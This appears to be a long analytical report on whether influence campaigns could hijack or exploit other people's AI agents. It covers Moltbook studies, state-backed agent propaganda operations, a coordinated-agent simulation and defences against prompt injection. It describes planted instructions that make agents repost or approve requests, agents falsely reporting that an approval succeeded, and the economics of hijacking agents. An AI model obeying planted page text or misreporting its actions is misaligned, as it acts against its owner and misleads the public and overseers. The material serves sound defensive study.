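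Votes are even less reliable. Attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the site rewards attacks. But four posts, all on their list of top-scoring attacks, had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each. Based on the averages the researchers report, these four hold about a third of all the points in the sample. The researchers never saw more than 10,037 agents active in 24 hours, so these scores can't reflect one vote from each active agent. Another post from the same period described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once.

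Moltbook's normal operation also distorts comment and vote counts. According to Zenity Labs, agents kept returning to the same popular posts and commenting again, which is partly why some posts had more than 100,000 comments. A second upvote from the same agent cancelled its first, so a post could keep gaining comments while its vote count rose and fell, even if no agent's opinion of it had changed. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes and discussion size are related differently on Moltbook than in human communities, and this voting rule may be one reason.

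Jose and colleagues found little sign that comments amplified political propaganda. Posts containing it received 8.0 comments on average, compared with 7.1 for posts that were neither political nor propaganda. About 69% of the comments on the political propaganda posts were themselves neither political nor propaganda. Agents replied with political propaganda somewhat more often under these posts than under ordinary ones, but such replies were rare in both cases, at 6.6% and 2.1% of comments.

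A comment counted as "neutral" could still endorse the post, as "Great point, thanks for sharing" would. The researchers did not measure whether commenters agreed, and they did not follow claims from one post to another. Their figures for comments would therefore not include an agent that read a false claim and later repeated it in a post of its own, which is how the newsletter's agent would spread the mayoral story.

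### How much of the activity came from people

A more basic objection to all these studies is that many of the agents may not have been acting on their own. The strongest evidence comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, whose researchers found a key in the site's public code that opened the whole database. Moltbook was advertising 1.5 million registered agents at the time, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register accounts in bulk, and a person could post as an "agent" with a simple command. The site could not check whether an AI had written the post.

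Moltbook added a puzzle in February to keep people out, though a person can have a model solve it. People could also still dictate an agent's posts word for word, as Zenity Labs did throughout its campaign. 10a Labs cites an analysis estimating that most active accounts may involve human influence. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and infer that people were running most agents interactively. But agents running on their own could produce the same pattern, because an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid.

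The ratio of 88 to 1 can also mislead because it counts registrations. Zhang and colleagues saw 27,269 agents in the site's first nine days, less than 2% of the 1.5 million registered. Most of the accounts seem to have been empty, and one person with a script could have created a large share of them. The ratio therefore shows that Moltbook's advertised size meant little, but not how many active agents a typical owner had or how closely owners directed them.

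Because of the database flaw, anyone who found the key could edit any post on the site until February 1. Wiz points out that this casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from that period. All three content studies include data from those days, but the problem matters most for Zhang and colleagues, whose sample covers only nine days.

Human direction does little to weaken the findings about what agents were exposed to. 10a Labs argues in *When Agents Talk* that a malicious instruction is just as dangerous to the agent reading it whether a person or another agent wrote it. Influence campaigns have people behind them anyway. Even if people wrote every planted instruction on Moltbook, agents still encountered these instructions, including ones to vote and repost, in ordinary forums.

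The laboratory results from the Zenity Labs campaign also remain valid, since the researchers ran those agents themselves and knew which models they used. The live results are less certain because some visitors may have been people, though people are unlikely to have accounted for most of the traffic. The posts were about an imaginary coordination project for agents and disappeared from view within minutes.

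A few accounts produced most of the propaganda, and if one person controlled several of the 50 most prolific, production was even more concentrated than Jose and colleagues could see. *When Agents Talk* reports that two accounts, probably belonging to one person, published 7,179 posts in a single day, equal to about 17% of all the posts the study classed as harmful over seventeen days.

Scripted accounts weaken the findings about responses most, because a script that posts the same comment under everything can neither be persuaded nor resist persuasion. If such scripts wrote many of the comments, the low rate of compliance and the neutral replies to propaganda are weak evidence of how a real agent would react to the same posts. Compliance among real agents could be higher or lower than 4.9%. The published data can't be used to determine which, because they don't identify the accounts where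 a model read the post before answering.

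## What campaigns do now and what other people's agents would add

Zenity Labs' harmless campaign on Moltbook needed other people's agents to respond to it, but the best-documented political campaigns of 2026 relied on their organisers' own tools. Some organisers built agents and gave them fake accounts, while others used chatbots much as an office worker would.

### Agents that campaigns run themselves

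Iran, China and two Israeli companies ran influence campaigns with their own agents in 2026, according to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). This New York Times article is based largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers. The organisers downloaded Chinese open models, which anyone can modify, and built agents on them. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the organisers had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

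OpenAI or Anthropic can ban a customer who misuses its models. But no company can shut down an open model running on the organiser's own hardware, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the New York Times article.

The Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments, shared popular memes and criticised the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed their accounts, which were active in the first half of the year. The follower count doesn't show how many people read the posts or agreed with them. People who knew about the campaigns described them as crude.

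One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, ran accounts that commented on the country's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. A US security official put the number of accounts in the thousands. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The agents left comments to attract engagement and, in his words, were not very successful.

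Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign and calls it defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He therefore has a reason to play down the results. Even so, the loss of nine in ten accounts suggests that working accounts may be harder to get than agents to run them.

### Fake journalists and a real research staff

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT in a more traditional way, a Russian one named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one named "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point scale of severity. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

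The Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It published more after the war between the United States and Iran began. Some of this propaganda appeared in established news outlets, which already had their own readers. The network also posted comments in bulk.

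The Russian operation set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of its work seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center hired local people who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was their own good-faith research rather than a chatbot's work. The organisers used ChatGPT for other jobs, such as making fake leaked documents.

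These employees were unwitting agents in Bittman's sense, like the Americans who staged rallies for Russian organisers in 2016. The campaign's organisers hired them even though a capable chatbot was available. A local researcher can interview people and put a real name on a study, which a hijacked agent could not easily do.

The organisers also used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, these reports helped to expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes similar work reports from a group of accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. That group also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there automatically,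 which put it partway between using a chatbot and running agents.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Influence operations are one of its seven categories of misuse, and the users it describes include state propaganda institutions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) recounts that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce large numbers of articles.

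Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so these cases can't show what a typical campaign does. But planning also worries Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, who told Bloomberg that AI helps foreign organisers plan operations and find audiences (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). An organiser could use the same help to work out which threads other people's agents are likely to read.

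### Ten agents with a candidate to promote

Agents that share a goal may need very little organising. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten agents campaigned for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Another 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 leaned toward the campaign's views and half leaned against them. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran each version three times.

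In the simplest version, the campaign agents were told their goal but not who else was working toward it. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. The most elaborate version added a private meeting every five rounds, where the agents reviewed how their posts had done and each suggested three tactics. A separate agent then combined the suggestions and ranked the best five.

The researchers measured coordination partly by density, the share of possible connections between the campaign agents that actually existed. Ten agents, for example, have 90 possible connections, because each can follow the other nine. The researchers also measured how often attention between the agents was mutual, how similar their posts were, and how much they reshared the same material.

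Giving the agents a list of teammates produced almost as much coordination as the meetings did. The agents boosted one another's posts and settled on the same talking points. One explained that it wanted to reshare a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". Their hashtag caught on earlier and spread further as the agents became better organised. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own account, reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

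"Autonomously" applies only to the tactics. Before the simulation began, the researchers gave each of the ten agents standing instructions to campaign. They also supplied the lists of teammates. None of the ten became a campaigner because of something it read on the platform.

The finding about coordination probably applies to real campaigns better than the finding about the hashtag, because an organiser's agents would also be language models. The simulated ordinary users stood in for people, who are less ready than the models to share whatever they believe. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses that the study was only a simulation.

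Hijacked agents would start with neither the goal nor the list. An organiser could put both in a planted comment, for example by naming five accounts whose posts deserve support. But if an agent follows the comment once and then returns to its owner's work, nothing would direct it back to those accounts the next day unless the instruction was also saved to its memory. Fifty hijacked agents might therefore all share the mayoral story without coordinating with each other.

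### Cases that come close to political hijacking

None of these campaigns is a documented example of an organiser hijacking other people's agents to spread political content. The nearest real cases each match only part of that description.

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). In this political campaign, tools that belonged to someone else relayed a planted claim, but nothing in the case suggests that the video contained instructions for them. The tools repeated the claims in their own answers and did not post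 them from a user's account.

Other organisers seem to have sought the same result on purpose. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 reports without named authors in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. That speed is easier to explain if the reports were meant for machines to read.

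Criminals, spammers and companies already plant instructions for AI agents for other purposes. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw, the assistant behind most Moltbook agents, among the methods of opportunistic criminals, who want access to systems and data they can sell. Spammers on Moltbook planted commands to upvote and follow, and companies have tried to plant preferences in assistants' memories to promote their products. An influence campaign could use any of these methods, but no case described here shows one doing so.

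The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. An AI company investigating misuse can look for customers who ask its models to do something forbidden. But an organiser who writes a planted comment by hand doesn't need to be a customer, and the owner whose agent obeys it has done nothing wrong. The platform sees a post from a genuine account. To recognise the hijacking, somebody would have to connect that post with the comment the agent had read, and the evidence linking them may exist only in the agent's log.

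### Reach, conversation and opinion

The value of a hijacked agent depends on what limits campaigns today. More accounts with real followers would help if campaigns lack reach, but extra reposts may add little if people already see the posts and aren't persuaded.

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* that AI could remove several limits on influence campaigns at once. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. A swarm could post the same story in many communities, using each one's slang, and like its own posts until the story appeared to have broad support. People who judge an opinion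 partly by how many others hold it might then adopt it.

The danger in this account is that the agents seem independent when they are not. A crowd can judge better than an expert, but only if its members judge separately. Fifty agents with one organiser supply one opinion, however different their posts look. Hijacked agents would seem even more independent, because their owners really are unconnected. They would not be a swarm by this definition, though, because they would neither work together nor adjust their message.

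Schroeder and colleagues write in *Science* that these harms depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content. They also report that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human labor, which AI could change. They add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so a lack of changed votes doesn't prove that it failed.

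Sceptics often use the 2016 result, but the campaign may have failed because people saw too little of the content, because the content was unpersuasive, or both. Most users saw very little of it, so it could hardly have changed their minds even if it was persuasive. The result also doesn't show that wider distribution would have worked. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar people who saw different amounts of the same campaign.

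DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but says questions remain about whether such campaigns influence public opinion. For example, the published figures for the Iranian and Israeli agents count accounts and followers, which doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

David Rand of Cornell University, who co-wrote the *Science* article, discussed evidence on the other side in an interview published as *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026). Some of the research showed that conversations with AI can change which candidate voters prefer. Other research found that chatbots could lastingly weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence.

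A model has far more opportunity to persuade someone in a conversation than through a repost, because the person is paying attention and the model can answer each objection. This favours a campaign's own agents, which can stay in a thread and argue for hours. If the teacher's agent shares an article and stops once its summary is finished, it won't be there to defend the article when her friends question it.

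A campaign may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from the Russian campaign Storm-1516. The stories were about extravagant purchases, including a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Linvill and Warren explained in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) that a story made up, on average, about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

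Each day, the researchers counted the posts about Zelenskyy and how many of those mentioned Cartier. They chose that keyword because almost nobody had mentioned the two together before the story, and almost anyone discussing the story had to use it. If 10,000 posts named Zelenskyy and 800 of them mentioned Cartier, the story's share was 8%. The researchers compared this share with the weeks before the story, when it was close to zero, and read a large sample of posts to check that the counts made sense.

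The 8% measures attention, so a post that ridicules the story counts as much as one that endorses it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have spread better than others that researchers never noticed. Linvill argues that Storm-1516 seeks attention, partly because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe.

Storm-1516 paid for that attention. Its organisers invented a story, placed it online and used influencers to spread it to communities that wanted it to be true, where ordinary people repeated it without knowing its source. Hijacked or relaying agents could do the influencers' job. They would be cheaper, but influencers have large audiences that follow them for their views.

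### What someone else's agent is worth

The best reason to hijack agents is that their owners have already spent time building accounts with followers. Most of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work, and even a working fake account starts with no friends. An organiser who hijacks the teacher's agent gets one post to her followers without creating an account.

Hijacking could also make the organiser harder to identify. Investigators can trace fake accounts through shared logins or purchases, and OpenAI learned about Dark Clark from what its organisers typed into ChatGPT. With the teacher's post, investigators can trace it to her and, if she still has her agent's log, to a comment that the organiser may have written from a disposable account. This advantage is smaller for an organiser who already runs an open model at home and leaves no record with an AI company.

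Getting enough posts is harder. If each hijacked agent's owner has 300 followers, it would take about 267 agents to match the Iranian accounts' 80,000. If one agent in 200 obeys the planted comment, roughly 53,000 agents able to post would have to read it. That would produce a single wave of posts, whereas the Iranian accounts could post to their followers every day for months.

An organiser's own agents also follow instructions to rewrite a message that isn't working, reply to critics or delete a post with a mistake. A hijacked agent may share the wrong link, add a warning that the story is unconfirmed, or write something its owner deletes within minutes. The organiser may never find out which of these happened.

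Planted text can also expose the campaign. Anyone can read a comment on a social platform, and a comment planted for agents must identify the story the organiser wants to promote. One suspicious reader can publish a screenshot that reveals both the method and the story. The agent's developer can then block that wording for all its customers. Fake accounts also get caught, but an ordinary post from one doesn't show that it is part of a campaign.

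Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some groups may welcome exposure, because news of a manipulation can spread as much confusion as the manipulation itself. If residents learned that agents had been posting from their neighbours' accounts, they might also start to doubt genuine posts about the election. Exposure would do much more harm to a campaign that wants people to believe one story.

An organiser who wants real accounts also has older ways to get them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to its own software as extra devices. The group suppressed read receipts so that victims would not notice while it copied their conversations. It wanted information, but somebody with that access could also send messages and choose every word. Hijacking an agent is more attractive than stealing accounts one at a time mainly when a single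 comment can reach many accounts.

### Campaigns that would gain

Hijacking suits a campaign that needs only one burst of activity and whose operators don't care what happens afterwards. In the last two days before a vote, a false story can spread before reporters have checked it, and a developer's update may come too late. If the burst came six months earlier, people would have time to find the planted comment.

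Hijacking people's agents also suits campaigns in small places. Fifty hijacked accounts with 300 followers each would have 15,000 followers in total, before allowing for overlap. That is trivial in a national election but could cover much of a town. Fake accounts are least convincing there, because residents may wonder why they have never met the people behind them. However, a small town may not have fifty people whose agents can post and will read the right thread.

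An agent logged in to its owner's messages can also reach private conversations, such as a family's group chat, that an organiser's fake accounts can't enter. Campaigns could use agents to upvote posts too, and owners are less likely to notice an upvote than a new post under their name. Even a modest number of early votes might help a story stay visible long enough for people to find it.

A campaign like Bogus Bylines would gain much less from other people's agents. Its invented journalists needed consistent biographies and a growing list of publications, which require control over the same identities for months. Long arguments in comment threads require similar control. An organiser would do better to use its own agents or hire people for these jobs.

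Agents that relay false claims would be useful to a wider range of campaigns. A false article contains no instruction that could expose the organiser, and people can read it too. The same article can mislead a chatbot, an AI search tool and a newsletter's posting agent. If all of them ignore it, the organiser loses only the cost of producing it, which AI has made very small.

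## Keeping page text from directing the agent

The teacher asked for a summary, but her agent also shared an article because a reply in the thread contained an instruction to share it. The agent's developer could train the model to ignore such instructions, scan pages for them, make the agent ask her before it posts, or write code that blocks some actions. The later defences in this list generally give stronger guarantees, but they also restrict the agent more.

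### Training the model

Developers train a model to ignore planted instructions by showing it examples and rewarding it for continuing with the owner's task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) reports that Google has trained Gemini, the model that operates its Chrome browser for users, on known attacks. Google also uses spotlighting, a set of techniques that steer the model to follow the user's instructions rather than those on the page.

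Training changes how the model tends to respond. It adds no checks while the agent works, so it takes none of the owner's time, but it fails whenever an attacker finds wording that still works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). The researchers compared fixed attacks with attacks that software kept revising. The table groups the results that Willison (2025) reproduces in *New prompt injection papers*.

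| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of revised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to resist | 3 | 0–28% | 95–99% |
| Training | 3 | 5–62% | 96–100% |
| Filters that scan the input | 4 | 0–26% | 71–94% |
| Checks that depend on something the attacker doesn't know | 2 | 0% | 80–89% |

Researchers tested each of these defences alone, but a company can combine several in one product. However, Chen and colleagues found that even newer models, from September 2026, followed the instructions in some attacks they had recognised.

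Written warnings take less work than training, but tests can overstate how well they work. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 without the warning. It succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties' roles and used standard permission wording. The samples are small, but a real attacker has no reason to supply such labels.

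### Scanning pages for instructions

A classifier is a separate model that reads a page and judges whether it contains an attack. Chrome runs one alongside its main model and blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch every attack.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five classifiers on pages from several sites, using 100 pages with planted instructions and 100 clean pages for each site. The results for X and Reddit are the most relevant to influence campaigns.

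| Classifier | Attacks missed on X | Clean X pages flagged | Attacks missed on Reddit | Clean Reddit pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0% | 31% | 0% | 27% |
| WARD | 0% | 26% | 1% | 32% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| BrowseSafe | 47% | 7% | 61% | 35% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 69% | 27% |

The three classifiers that caught nearly every attack also flagged about a quarter to a third of ordinary pages. If one page in 1,000 contained a planted instruction, a classifier that caught every attack but flagged 26% of clean pages would raise about 260 false alarms for each real attack. A developer could make it less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

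Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls catching 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security, because a determined attacker will look for something in the other 5%. That standard suits theft better than an influence campaign, because such a filter could block most of the campaign's posts. But copies of the same filter will usually classify the same comment the same way, so a comment that passes one may pass them all.

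### Asking the owner

Chrome asks for confirmation before its agent opens certain sensitive sites such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase, a message or another "consequential" action. Code can check a site against a list, but deciding which actions are consequential takes judgement. Parker does not give public posts as an example, and sharing a news article may look harmless to the agent.

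OpenAI's Atlas had a "watch mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the owner stopped watching the tab. When Willison tried it with GitHub and an online bank, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application. He also objects that such features leave security decisions to owners, which he considers unfair to almost anyone.

Owners may approve a request without reading it, as Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) acknowledges. The agent's explanation can also mislead them. In 53 of Hossen's runs, a planted note prompted the agent to approve an access request, but a website blocked the request. In 49 of these runs, the agent ended by advising its owner to approve the request, usually in the note's own words. In two others, it wrongly reported that the approval had gone through. A confirmation box is therefore safer if software fills it with the exact post, account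 and destination instead of the agent's summary.

Asking the owner to confirm each post works best when posts are rare. If the teacher has asked only for a summary, a request to approve sharing an article with her followers should surprise her. A bakery owner who approves forty replies a day will probably stop reading them closely, and a posting agent that always waits for approval saves its owner much less work.

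### Limits enforced in code

An agent that is logged out of its owner's accounts can't post from them, however convincing the planted text. Willison recommends this arrangement, and Atlas offered it as "logged out mode". However, the agent also can't post when its owner wants it to.

Chrome's design is less drastic. For each task, the browser keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate model, which doesn't see page content, decides which sites belong on the lists, and the browser enforces them. The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may click and type.

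Another isolated model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the owner's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so planted text can't reach it directly. If the teacher's agent tried to share an article when she had asked for a summary, the mismatch would be grounds for a veto. Those grounds would be weaker if she had asked the agent to share something about the election.

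Limits of this kind cover only the actions that somebody thought to restrict, which is why Atlas's block on Amazon purchases failed.

In October 2026, Hossen proposed putting the check on the website that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the website gets a list of what the owner's task authorises, down to the specific account or web address. It rejects any other request, even one from a logged-in browser. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent still followed the planted note and sent the request, but the website rejected it. The request went through in all 73 runs where the task named the action.

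The details on the list matter. In one test, the task named one account, but the page asked for access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account in all five runs, and the website refused each time.

This protection requires owners to be specific. A request to "complete any pending setup tasks" authorises nothing under Hossen's rule, so the owner must restate it with the exact address. The website also has to detect that an agent is acting and receive the list through a channel that page text can't reach. Hossen's program for making the list recognised only two fixed forms of request, and a version for everyday language would make mistakes.

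Hossen tested access permissions and the registration of web addresses that receive account data, but did not test social media posts. A social network could apply the same idea by accepting, say, only one reply in one thread from the teacher's account. The bakery's list could allow replies but not reposts, which would have blocked the repost of the mayoral story. But a list of permitted actions does not control what a reply contains if the owner leaves the wording to the agent.

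### Tracking where text came from

Provenance inside an agent is a record of where each piece of text came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses such records to limit the influence of untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted pages. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which works roughly as follows:

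1. The planner sees only the owner's request and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. The reader extracts what the plan asks for, such as a summary or a date. It has no tools, so it can't post anything.
3. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs the plan. It marks each piece of text with its source and with who may receive it.
4. When the plan combines pieces of text, the interpreter combines their marks. A sentence built from the owner's words and a stranger's comment carries both sources.
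5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the marks against a policy. One policy might require that the recipient of a message come from the owner, and the interpreter would refuse a recipient taken from a web page.

A planted instruction can reach the reader model but not the planner model, so it can't add a step to the plan. The policies in the last step are a separate protection. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that without them, CaMeL still separates the two models but does not check how data flows between actions.

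Source marks can protect secrets or decisions. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality (keeping private information from people who shouldn't receive it) and integrity (keeping untrustworthy information from influencing important actions). Stopping an agent from spreading a campaign is mainly a matter of integrity.

Even when an agent follows a fixed plan, untrusted text can determine which branch of the plan it takes, but can't create a new branch, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related system, gives a sound guarantee for the programs that agents write and run in practice.

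### What tracking costs

The overhead of separating the two models is clearest in agents that operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Because the planner never sees the screen, its plan has to cover every page the agent might meet, including login forms and cookie banners. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on an older test with simple text tools, and the agent used almost twice as many tokens as an unprotected one.

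The adapted agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. When only the first attempt counted, the figure was 28%. The difference matters for an agent that posts, because a failed attempt may already have published something.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because the software could not determine what a click would do. A command to send an email names its recipient and text, while a command to click at a point on the screen could open a menu or publish a post. Source tracking should therefore suit the bakery's agent, which posts through a programming interface, better than the teacher's browsing agent. In the researchers' tests, deceptive page elements still led the reader to choose the wrong branch of a plan, and extra checks did not reliably prevent this.

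Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard is less restrictive because it lets a single model both read pages and plan. It applies a version of the browser's same-origin policy to what that model writes. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard marks the text with the site it came from. When the agent writes something new, the model identifies which earlier texts it used, and the new text gets their marks. If the agent is about to type text from one site into another, SOPGuard pauses and prompts the owner.

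The researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and tested whether planted text could make the agent copy private information between sites. Without SOPGuard, hand-written attacks on BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 succeeded in 27% to 71% of tests on imitation X pages and 3% to 42% on imitation Reddit pages, depending on where the private information came from. SOPGuard reduced the rate to zero in the benchmark. Tasks took about 2% to 6% longer with it, and the researchers found no measurable loss of usefulness. Those measurements do not include the attention owners must give to confirmation requests.

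The zero success rate also doesn't guarantee protection, because SOPGuard relies on a model to decide which marks new text inherits. Answers from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 overlapped with the correct list of sites by at least 95.5% on average, but a smaller model did worse. Attacks written to confuse this step raised the success rate slightly. SOPGuard could instead give new text the mark of every site the agent had visited, but it would then interrupt owners constantly.

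SOPGuard's rule has a larger gap for influence campaigns, which can spread within a single site. Wang and colleagues designed the rule to stop information from crossing between sites. If the teacher's agent reads a thread on one social network and tries to paste its link into another, SOPGuard prompts her for approval first. If the agent posts the link on the network where it found the thread, the source and destination match, so SOPGuard allows the post.

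### "Summarise this thread and post my view"

Suppose the teacher asks her agent to summarise the election thread and post her view that people should wait for the town auditor's report. With strict source tracking, the planner writes its plan before the agent opens the thread. The plan is to open the thread, get a summary from the reader, show it to the teacher and post her sentence as a reply.

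| What the thread contains | What could happen without tracking | What happens with strict tracking |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to share an article first | The agent shares it | The plan has no step for sharing, so the agent doesn't |
| An instruction to send the reply to a different account | The agent sends it there | The interpreter accepts only the destination in her request |
| An instruction to add a slogan to her view | The agent adds it | The agent posts only her sentence |
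| Twenty comments asserting that the candidate took money | The summary repeats the claim | The summary repeats the claim |

Her request is easy to protect because she supplied both the words and the destination. If she had written only "post my view", the agent would have to write the post itself, perhaps from her earlier posts and the arguments in the thread. Text based on the thread gets the same mark as the thread, so a strict policy would block it. The same policy would prevent the bakery's agent from answering customers, because every useful reply depends on what a customer wrote.

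Developers can relax the policy by allowing less trusted data to influence a protected decision, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls "endorsement". The bakery's owner could let customers' comments shape the wording of replies but not the choice of action or account. The agent still couldn't repost the mayoral story, though a comment might lead it to mention the story in a reply.

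A condition in the request can also give a campaign some control. If the teacher asks the agent to post her view only when most people in the thread agree with her, fifty fake accounts can determine whether it posts, even though the agent follows her plan exactly.

The planted claim gets through for a different reason. The twenty comments contain no instructions, and the interpreter correctly marks the summary as text from the thread. The mark doesn't show whether the claim is true or whether one person controls all twenty accounts. If the teacher believes the summary and asks the agent to post that the candidate should withdraw, her new request counts as trusted because she wrote it.

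The newsletter's agent can publish the story whether or not its owner believes it. Its standing task is to publish what local people are discussing, so any workable policy must let text from strangers into its posts. Source marks would still help if the agent published them. Readers could then see, for example, that the story came from three websites created the previous month, but they would have to judge those sites themselves.

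### Why protecting private data does not prevent amplification

Under Willison's widely used "lethal trifecta" rule, an agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Such an agent can follow a planted instruction to find its owner's secrets and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that Willison saw the trifecta in agents on Moltbook, whose owners had given them access to private emails and data.

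To spread a campaign's story, an agent only needs to read untrusted content and be able to publish. The bakery's agent reads public comments and writes public replies. Even if its owner removed its access to every customer record and private message, a planted comment could still make it repost the mayoral story, because the organiser supplies the story and needs none of the bakery's private data.

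Meta's Agents Rule of Two extends the trifecta to cover actions as well as data theft. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. Meta's diagram originally labelled each pair "safe". Willison objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

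Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems can act only on systems that don't matter to its user's security. So whether the rule covers the bakery's agent depends on whether the bakery's social media account counts as sensitive. A stolen password clearly threatens the bakery's security, but an unwanted repost mostly harms other people. Meta also says that following the rule is not enough to stop spam from spreading, or to prevent what it considers less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

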